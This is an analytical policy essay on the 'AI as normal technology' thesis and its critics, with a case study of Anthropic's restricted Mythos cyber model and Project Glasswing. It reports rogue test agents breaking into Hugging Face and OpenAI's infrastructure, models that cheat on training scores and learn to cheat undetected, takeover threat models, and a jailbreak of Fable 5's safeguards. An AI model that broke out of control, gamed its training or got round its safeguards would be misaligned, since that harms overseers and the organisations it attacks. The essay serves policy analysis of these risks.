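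McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports a similar pattern. Among companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, the share expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year. The share of firms reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%. The earnings figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because productivity can rise without raising earnings. If every firm in an industry cuts its costs by the same amount, competition may force them to pass the savings to customers, leaving profits unchanged. Firms that are still paying to reorganise would also report no gain.

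The economy as a whole also looks normal. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, observed that three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, American growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. Employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable.

ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users. Narayanan and Kapoor had dismissed its early growth to 100 million users in two months as the enthusiasm of early adopters, and noted that it apparently had only 200 million a year later. If those figures are comparable with the latest one, growth picked up again after the early adopters had joined, which their explanation would not lead us to expect. The user count doesn't measure how much people use ChatGPT or what they use it for.

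Revenue is a better measure of how much people use AI, because customers tend to pay more when they use more. OpenAI's annualised revenue grew from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News, and The Business Times put it above $40 billion in August 2026. That is equivalent to less than 0.2% of American GDP. If it doubled every year, it would reach about 1% of today's GDP in roughly three years, which would be unusually fast for a normal technology. But some of the revenue may come from firms that are experimenting with AI and will later stop.

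The evidence counts heavily against forecasts that AI would transform the economy by 2026. It is not yet enough to distinguish the decades-long transformation Narayanan and Kapoor predict from one that takes ten years, because the first few years of both would look much the same. A better test would be the share of working hours in which people rely on AI for consequential tasks. A rise in that share from a few per cent to a quarter within two or three years would be hard to reconcile with their account.

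### Why attackers need not wait

Slow diffusion is reassuring about jobs but not about crime. A hospital has to retrain staff and satisfy regulators before it benefits from a new model, while a criminal can download the model and use it the same day. Kapoor and Narayanan make this point themselves in a May 2026 reply to Thompson, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A reader can accept either of their arguments without the other because, as they explain, the one about jobs rests on the speed of diffusion, while the one about misuse rests on the offence-defence balance and on society's ability to build up its defences.

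Narayanan and Kapoor originally argued that a model often lacks the context needed to recognise a harmful request. A fraudster may use a model to read social media profiles, choose targets and write a persuasive email. Each step is innocent on its own, and a model that writes the email can't distinguish fraud from marketing. They conclude that the main defences should be outside the model, in email filters, browsers, operating systems and staff training, where defences against human fraudsters have developed over decades.

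"AI as Normal Technology" argues that a model often lacks the context to tell whether a request is malicious. This is convincing for fraud, but less so for requests that are suspicious in almost any context, such as detailed help with making a pandemic virus more infectious. A few legitimate researchers may need such help, but a developer could check who they are. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather control the purchase of materials and equipment, which stops attackers whether or not they used AI. Both defences could operate at once, and anyone who thinks one may fail has a reason to want the other.

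### Thompson's objection and "extraordinary" intervention

Thompson admires the 2025 essay and accepts most of what it says about jobs, but he thinks AI is too dangerous to count as a normal technology. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he argues that AI can develop dangerous abilities that even its developers don't know about, so the history of other general-purpose technologies is a poor guide to AI. He concludes that governments may have to take extraordinary measures, including preventing companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

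Kapoor and Narayanan answer by asking what makes a measure extraordinary. They identify three marks:

- It is precautionary, restricting people because of harm that someone expects and not harm that has happened. It is more extraordinary if a less restrictive alternative would work.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
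- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

The more of the three marks a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. "AI as Normal Technology" places voluntary testing before release fairly low on this scale and calls American export controls on chips a modest intervention. A presidential order banning open-weight models in case terrorists used them would have all three marks.

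The marks are useful for comparing policies, but they don't separate Kapoor and Narayanan's own proposals from the ones they oppose. For example, they want companies that make DNA to order to screen orders better. A law requiring this would be precautionary, since nobody has yet caused a pandemic with mail-order DNA, and the burden would fall on sellers who have done nothing wrong. It would have two of the three marks even if a legislature passed it in the ordinary way. They could correctly reply that screening costs little and leaves honest customers free to buy. But that defence depends mainly on the burden being small, and a light restriction on AI models might pass the same test.

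Their reply also doesn't fully answer Thompson's objection. Officials can't easily prepare specific defences if nobody knows which dangers a new model will bring. General preparations, such as better hospitals and early-warning systems, would help with many unexpected dangers. Testing before release would also help by revealing some dangers in advance, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that it could give defenders time.

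### The costs of nonproliferation

One of Kapoor and Narayanan's objections to nonproliferation is that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, which gave governments something physical to control. Controls on nuclear weapons have still required decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. The objection overlooks the chips needed for training, but it holds for published weights, which can be copied.

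"AI as Normal Technology" expects controls on AI to grow. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months, a government that wants to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation has to restrict open models, then perhaps paid access to closed ones, and then the publication of research. The paper asks supporters of intervention to say in advance where they would stop. This is a reasonable request, but one restriction leads to the next only if nothing holds people back, and the paper's own historical examples suggest that something often does.

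In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. The American government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption later made online banking possible. These cases show that governments overreach when they are frightened of a technology, but in both cases democratic institutions eventually corrected the mistake.

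Nonproliferation can create dangers of its own. In the 2000s, worms spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. Similarly, if thousands of products rely on one of a few permitted AI models, a flaw in that model exposes them all. Concentration also leaves fewer researchers with the access they need to study safety. A society that relies on restricting access to AI may neglect other defences and be unprepared when a model leaks or training becomes cheap.

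### The case for resilience

Resilience is a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm from any source. Kapoor and Narayanan argue for it mainly from the history of computer security. When worms began to cause billions of dollars in damage, software companies paid people to report flaws, tested their programs automatically and distributed fixes faster. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Automatic tools have been better than people at finding flaws for years, and anyone could download them for free. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because defenders had fuller access to their own systems.

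The history is encouraging, but Kapoor and Narayanan admit the transition was painful. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They also expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk from AI. Older flaw-finding tools only listed possible bugs, and a person had to do the rest. Agents can now carry out much of an attack themselves, so attackers need less skill than they did in the period Kapoor and Narayanan use as a precedent.

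For biology, "AI as Normal Technology" recommends that governments screen DNA orders, track dangerous materials and pay trusted experts to look for gaps in these controls. These measures would make an attack less likely, but they block attackers more than they help society recover. Resilience is more attractive where harm is limited and can be repaired quickly than where one failure could kill millions.

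Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies by whether the policies would still help if AI turned out not to be a normal technology. Protecting the free press, funding research on risks, requiring companies to report accidents and protecting whistleblowers would help in any future. Releasing open models, encouraging competition and spreading authority among several regulators would help if AI is normal, but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing the second group cautiously and being ready to change course.

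That last piece of advice is hard to follow because developers cannot withdraw an open-weight model once they have released it. It also requires a judgement about how likely superintelligence is, and Narayanan and Kapoor think such probabilities are too poorly grounded to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, but there is no comparable record for AI catastrophes, and forecasters' estimates differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that people with different beliefs can accept. But where no such policy exists, a government that permits open models has implicitly judged the danger to be acceptably low.

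Governments have so far done little to build resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan blame a federal government that finds it hard to pass laws, spend money well and coordinate its agencies. Restricting a few companies is easier, since the president can sometimes act alone. This is a serious problem for their proposal, because a government that is too slow to protect thousands of hospitals may do better with a less efficient policy that it can carry out.

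### Critics on superintelligence and loss of control

Some objections are mostly about the word "normal", which has no bearing on policy. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Narayanan himself expects AI to automate a broad range of human work, which would be highly abnormal. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Yascha Mounk suggested to him that something on the scale of electricity feels abnormal too. Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded that "AI as Technology" might have been a better title in an ideal world.

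The blogger oliviahelens raises a more substantial problem in *AI is Not Normal Technology*. The post grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. A version on the forum LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, objects that they infer from the gradual arrival of AI's impacts that AI is continuous with past technologies. This does not follow, because a gradual process such as ageing can end in something quite unlike its earlier stages. Narayanan and Kapoor need a separate argument that people will stay in control throughout, and their distinction between ability and power is meant to supply it.

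Thompson presents the case that AI will start to improve itself. Each model would build a better one, and terrifying abilities could appear quickly. He contrasts AI with cars, which changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets. He cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who put the chance of such self-improvement by 2028 at 60%.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most limits on an AI system's power lie outside it. A system that redesigns itself still has to wait for a clinical trial or persuade a regulator. They also expected AI's role in AI research to grow gradually, with no sudden start to self-improvement. An August 2026 essay, listed in their *At a glance*, concludes from two case studies that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Anthropic reports that the share of research Claude leads rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, which fits rather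 badly with gradual growth, although people still set the direction. The reply about outside limits is also weak for hacking, where a better model needs no trial or permit. In a footnote to their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement.

Critics who fear a loss of control have better evidence than they did in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor had called catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its developer's or user's intentions with disastrous results, the most speculative of the risks they considered. By "speculative" they meant that we don't know whether the danger exists at all, though they think research could show whether it does. They compared it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth. Whether it would hit was already determined, and more observations settled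 the question. The risk of nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because it depends on events that have not happened.

A speculative risk can still be a large one, and the comparison with an asteroid is reassuring only if researchers find out in time whether the risk is real. Astronomers had years to do this before the possible impact in 2032, but AI researchers don't know how long they have.

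Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that organisations would filter out misaligned systems. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before trusting it with anything important. This argument does not cover systems that take access for themselves, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. In Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says that those agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure.

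Paul Christiano (2026), a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board and former head of safety at CAISI, argues in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that the break-in followed nearly the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. He sees two main differences: the agents did not see people as obstacles, and they did not aim for complete control. He thinks the chance of a takeover would be roughly 50% if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. His claim about training matters more for the debate because researchers can test it. He says that developers train models to earn high scores, which leads models to cheat, and that penalising cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly.

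If that happens often, it undermines the belief that dangerous behaviour will be noticed while it is still minor. A developer who sees fewer incidents might have a safer model or one that is better at cheating undetected. Narayanan and Kapoor had described deception as an engineering problem that defenders can tackle with the advantage of being able to look inside the system. How much they can use that advantage depends on unfinished research.

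### What the authors changed after the summer of 2026

Two months after the Hugging Face break-in, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) published *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, their longest work on safety since the original essay. In it, they position themselves between two camps. Many people in AI safety saw the incidents as an alignment failure that would get worse as agents learned to hide their reasoning, while security specialists mostly saw companies that had neglected basic precautions.

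Kapoor and Narayanan side mainly with the security specialists. They believe known methods of control would have prevented the break-in, and that extra money would do more good in control than in alignment. But they reject the idea that 30-year-old security practices are enough, since controlling more capable agents will take new research. They also want someone to turn existing research into usable tools, and companies to reorganise so that staff use them. They want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do.

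Narayanan and Kapoor admit to three mistakes. They paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test models. They were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, so they underestimated how quickly it could improve at hacking.

The first admission affects a central part of the thesis. Their 2025 guide had stated that risks appear when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, and that the speed of development was therefore less of a worry. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so a regulator who looked only at how people use AI would have had nothing to inspect. The claim about deployment still holds for jobs and productivity, but it is wrong as a general rule about danger.

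"AI as Normal Technology" based its confidence in companies partly on driverless cars. Waymo was cautious and led the market, while Cruise lost its licence after a more aggressive approach and Uber had to sell its driverless unit. Customers and regulators could see those failures on the road, but outsiders may learn of a problem in an AI developer's internal test only if it reaches another company's computers or the developer discloses it. Liability would give developers a stronger motive to prevent harm from these tests, although it works poorly for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

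Proponents of the "normal technology" view maintain that their "continuity hypothesis" has held up. The rogue agents came to public attention while they were still far from causing serious harm, they covered their tracks badly, and the public reacted fiercely. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose two authors claim no expertise in AI, draws a similar conclusion from the history of environmental alarms, that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit and need less sweeping measures. One summer of visible failures gives this view only limited support, because agents that hid their tracks well would not have appeared in the evidence.

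Kapoor and Narayanan do not think rogue agents are catastrophic in themselves. They would identify each way in which agents could do serious harm and build defences against it, starting with hacking, then biology and military AI. This approach makes the problem manageable and gives governments work they can start immediately. Its weakness, as Thompson found, is that a list of specific dangers covers only those someone has thought of.

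AI companies have begun to propose limits on development itself. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes a commitment by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want evolving limits on how much smarter than people an AI system may become. Their proposal depends on the single scale of intelligence that Narayanan and Kapoor reject, and nobody could enforce it without first agreeing how to measure the gap. The 14-day rule is easier to check, because an auditor with access to Anthropic's records could see when staff first used a model for research. It also resembles the standards for how companies govern themselves that Kapoor and Narayanan now regard as a key way to slow the frontier down.

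## One release seen through each framework: Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to put its most capable model on general sale because it thought the model was too good at hacking. The decision is a useful test case because a policymaker could apply any of the seven frameworks to much the same facts.

### What Anthropic released, and to whom

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the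 flaw.

Anthropic held the model back because it didn't yet have safeguards that could block the most dangerous output, and because it expected similar abilities to spread soon, perhaps to less careful developers. Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start. It gave access to partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could look for flaws in their own and open-source software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, thought the restriction sounded necessary.

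Britain's AISI tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The network had no active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The results are therefore good evidence of danger to small, weakly defended networks, but not to well-defended ones.

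On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the project. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said the company had still not developed the safeguards for a general release. A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

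Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which went only to Glasswing partners, have the same underlying model but different safeguards. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic expected this to happen in less than 5% of sessions.

On 12 June, the American government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone that day. The government's letter gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), so the public account of the government's reasons comes mostly from the company. Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got the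 model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic objected that this was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

The government lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that a new classifier blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and quick warnings about ways round their safeguards. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) called the result a "fragile truce".

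### Seven descriptions of the same model

The policies below are the ones each account most naturally supports, though the accounts' authors might not all agree. Some accounts support a policy only with extra premises.

| Framework | What it draws attention to | Likely policy | Fact that would change the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman's four features | A few people could do the work of many skilled hackers | Restrict access while defenders prepare | Defenders gain more than attackers from the same model |
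| "The AI Power Paradox" | One company's restriction doesn't bind its rivals | Common rules for all developers | Most of the harm comes from separate, limited attacks |
| General-purpose technology | Users lose the model's other benefits | Release it with filters, and pay for repairs | Losses from attacks exceed the gains from wider use |
| Degrees of transformation | Software security may have changed for good | Prepare for permanently faster repairs | The surge in new flaws ends |
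| Capability levels and agent profiles | Skill at hacking, and the permissions users give the model | Test hacking separately, and grant access in tiers | The model fails against defended networks |
| Legal thresholds | Training compute and the developer's size | Require tests, security and incident reports | Smaller training runs produce the same ability |
| Normal technology | Slow repairs in ordinary organisations | Invest in defence, with a short delay at most | Open-weight models stay years behind |

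Asymmetry and omni-use are the features of Suleyman's account that matter most here. Anthropic attributes the model's skill at hacking to its general skill at programming and reasoning, so a developer can't easily remove one and keep the other. That helps to explain why Anthropic put filters around Fable 5 instead of building a model that knew less. The argument for restriction depends on whom the ability helps. Epoch AI separates finding a flaw from developing an exploit, which is a way to use the flaw in an attack. It found that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance at developing exploits, but was less sure about finding flaws, because the project also brought a surge in spending on the search. This distinction favours caution, because attackers need both skills while defenders mainly need to find flaws. However, a working exploit also helps defenders by confirming that a suspected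 flaw is real, which saves them time.

Bremmer and Suleyman's essay makes Anthropic's decision look inadequate rather than wrong. OpenAI had put GPT-5.5 on sale, and it did as well on AISI's simulated attack as the first version of Mythos Preview. The June order had the same weakness. Anthropic found that every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the demonstration in the Amazon report. If that is right, the order kept foreigners from something they could already get elsewhere. Common rules would avoid this weakness, though partial restrictions can still help where each attack hurts only one organisation.

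The release also tested the essay's idea of including companies in governance. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. The draft rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily people could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. A shared scale would have given the government a better basis for its decision, but companies would benefit from one that makes most jailbreaks look minor.

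Someone who thinks of Mythos as a general-purpose technology would ask what the public lost between April and June. The payments company Stripe told Anthropic that in a day Fable 5 had made a change throughout 50 million lines of code that would have taken a team more than two months. A company's early praise for a supplier's product isn't strong evidence, but if such gains are real, the public would lose a lot from a long delay. Filters take away less, since more than 95% of sessions never trigger them. They mostly affect particular users, such as biologists, because Opus 4.8 initially handled most requests about their subject.

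The degrees of transformation give little guidance on whether to release the model. They do raise the question of whether software will always need faster repairs or whether the surge of newly found flaws will end. Evidence from the code library curl hints that the surge could end. Its maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools, and Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. But curl is among the most heavily checked programs, and programmers elsewhere keep adding new flaws.

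In DeepMind's grid, Anthropic's claim would put Mythos Preview at about the Expert or Virtuoso level for hacking, although AISI didn't compare it with a representative sample of human hackers. That level alone doesn't settle who should have access. A bank that lets the model read the bank's own code gives it much less power than a criminal does by connecting it to someone else's network. Anthropic's policy later reflected this difference when it introduced three tiers of access for security professionals in October. AISI plans tests against active defenders, and the results could justify looser or stricter tiers.

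Compute thresholds can't distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5, because the two share an underlying model and therefore the same training compute. Yet one will help with a cyberattack and the other usually won't. The laws address safeguards through the duties they impose on developers, not through the threshold. The June order instead distinguished citizens from foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, regards this as an escalation in American export controls. Nationality is a poor guide to how dangerous a user is. The order excluded a trusted foreign engineer at Anthropic, and would have allowed an American criminal to keep using Fable 5 if the company had been able to tell citizens from foreigners.

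Kapoor and Narayanan's view of AI as normal technology is compatible with Project Glasswing. In May, they wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the project was important but insufficient, and accepted that restricting access might help in the short run. The June order is harder to reconcile with their view. It was precautionary, burdened a company and its customers because of what others might do, and took effect at once without a public process. By their criteria, it needed an especially strong justification, and the evidence Anthropic describes was weak.

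### How long the head start lasts

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months in hacking. This also suggests how long defenders have before anyone can download a model as capable as today's best closed ones. The estimate comes from tests of two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched models from February on short hacking tasks and one from the previous November on simulated networks.

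Counting from 7 April, that lag would give defenders until sometime between early August and early November. AISI warns against using its figures this way, because open-weight models may not repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. If closed models in general needed seven months to reach its level, and open-weight models followed 4 to 7 months later, defenders would have 11 to 14 months, until the spring of 2027. This estimate is rough, and defenders could have less time if a developer copied Mythos Preview's abilities.

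Early evidence fits the longer estimate better. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, performed significantly below the most capable models. It completed a simulated network attack once. But TechInformed reports that it never ran code of its choice in 41 tasks involving flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average.

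### What defenders have to do with it

Unless someone repairs the flaws, a delay only postpones the attacks. The most useful figures on repairs come from the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which covers more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview estimated that it had found 6,202 serious flaws in them. Security firms and Anthropic checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 as serious. At that rate, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would be serious. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 75.

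If all 75 repairs came in the six and a half weeks after the April announcement, maintainers repaired about 50 a month, or 1.3% of the 3,900. The table shows how many flaws would remain at this rate and at two faster ones, assuming maintainers repair a constant share of the remaining flaws each month and programmers add no new ones.

| Share repaired each month | Left after 4 months | Left after 7 months | Left after 14 months |
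|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | 95% | 91% | 83% |
| 10% | 66% | 48% | 23% |
| 30% | 24% | 8% | Less than 1% |

At the early repair rate, even 14 months would achieve little. But tripling the rate from 10% to 30% would leave about as few flaws after four months as the 10% rate would after 14. Governments and companies can therefore make up for a short delay by paying for faster repairs, but a long delay helps little if repairs stay slow.

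The early rate was probably lower than is typical. Many of the reports were recent, and maintainers took two weeks on average to repair a serious flaw. Anthropic also suspected that it had missed some repairs. But it admitted that the maintainers were overloaded, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly. Companies that repair their own code can move much faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, though some may not have been serious.

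A repair protects people only once they install it. By convention, researchers give a maintainer 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. If the maintainer uses all 90, a four-month head start leaves about 30 days for every hospital and power company that runs the software to update it. Publishing the repair also gives attackers a clue to where the flaw was, which makes slow updates more dangerous. For the head start to be worthwhile, maintainers need people who can check reports and write repairs, and the organisations that use their software need to install updates in days or weeks. Those organisations also need protection that doesn't depend on any one repair, such as a second login step and records that reveal an intruder.

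Anthropic's spending in April didn't match these needs very well. It offered up to 25 times as much in Mythos Preview credits as it gave in cash to open-source groups. The imbalance is smaller than it looks, because partners can use the model to write repairs as well as to find flaws. In June, Anthropic announced that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws towards repairing them.

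### Was the restriction worth it?

Supporters of the restriction can point out that it was easy to reverse. The public waited only two months for most of the model's abilities, and in that time defenders found flaws in software that billions of people use. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser. Such repairs remain useful after the restriction ends. Epoch AI also thinks that if Mythos-level hacking became widely available, defenders would probably have to repair flaws much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks.

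Critics doubt that the time was well used. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that developers had repaired almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic expected people to trust figures they couldn't check. Some of the secrecy is reasonable, because publishing an unrepaired flaw would help criminals. In April, Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of many flaws, which will let it prove later that it knew about them. But a fingerprint doesn't let outsiders check how serious a flaw is, so an independent body should audit the figures in the meantime.

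Another objection is that a head start helps mainly those who get access. The project had about 50 partners at first and about 200 after the June expansion, but Anthropic itself thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the best tools. Kapoor and Narayanan want AI-assisted security tests for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, and rewards for reporting flaws that cover more than technology companies' products. Few such organisations could do this without outside money.

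Money may matter more once attackers have similar models. AISI found that Mythos Preview kept improving with more computing power. Willison (2026) describes Drew Breunig's conclusion that defenders must spend more on finding flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them. That conclusion is a little too pessimistic for shared software, because thousands of companies can split the cost of checking a program they all use. It is more worrying for a hospital with its own software. One of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 to run with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the less capable DeepSeek V4-Pro.

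On balance, the restriction in April was justified because it sacrificed little and the possible harm was large. The case for continuing to restrict the whole model was much weaker once Anthropic had filters that stopped most dangerous requests. The filters can prolong defenders' head start against hackers while people use the model for other work. They will become less useful when criminals can download an equally capable model without them, and Anthropic would then have a good reason to relax them for honest programmers.
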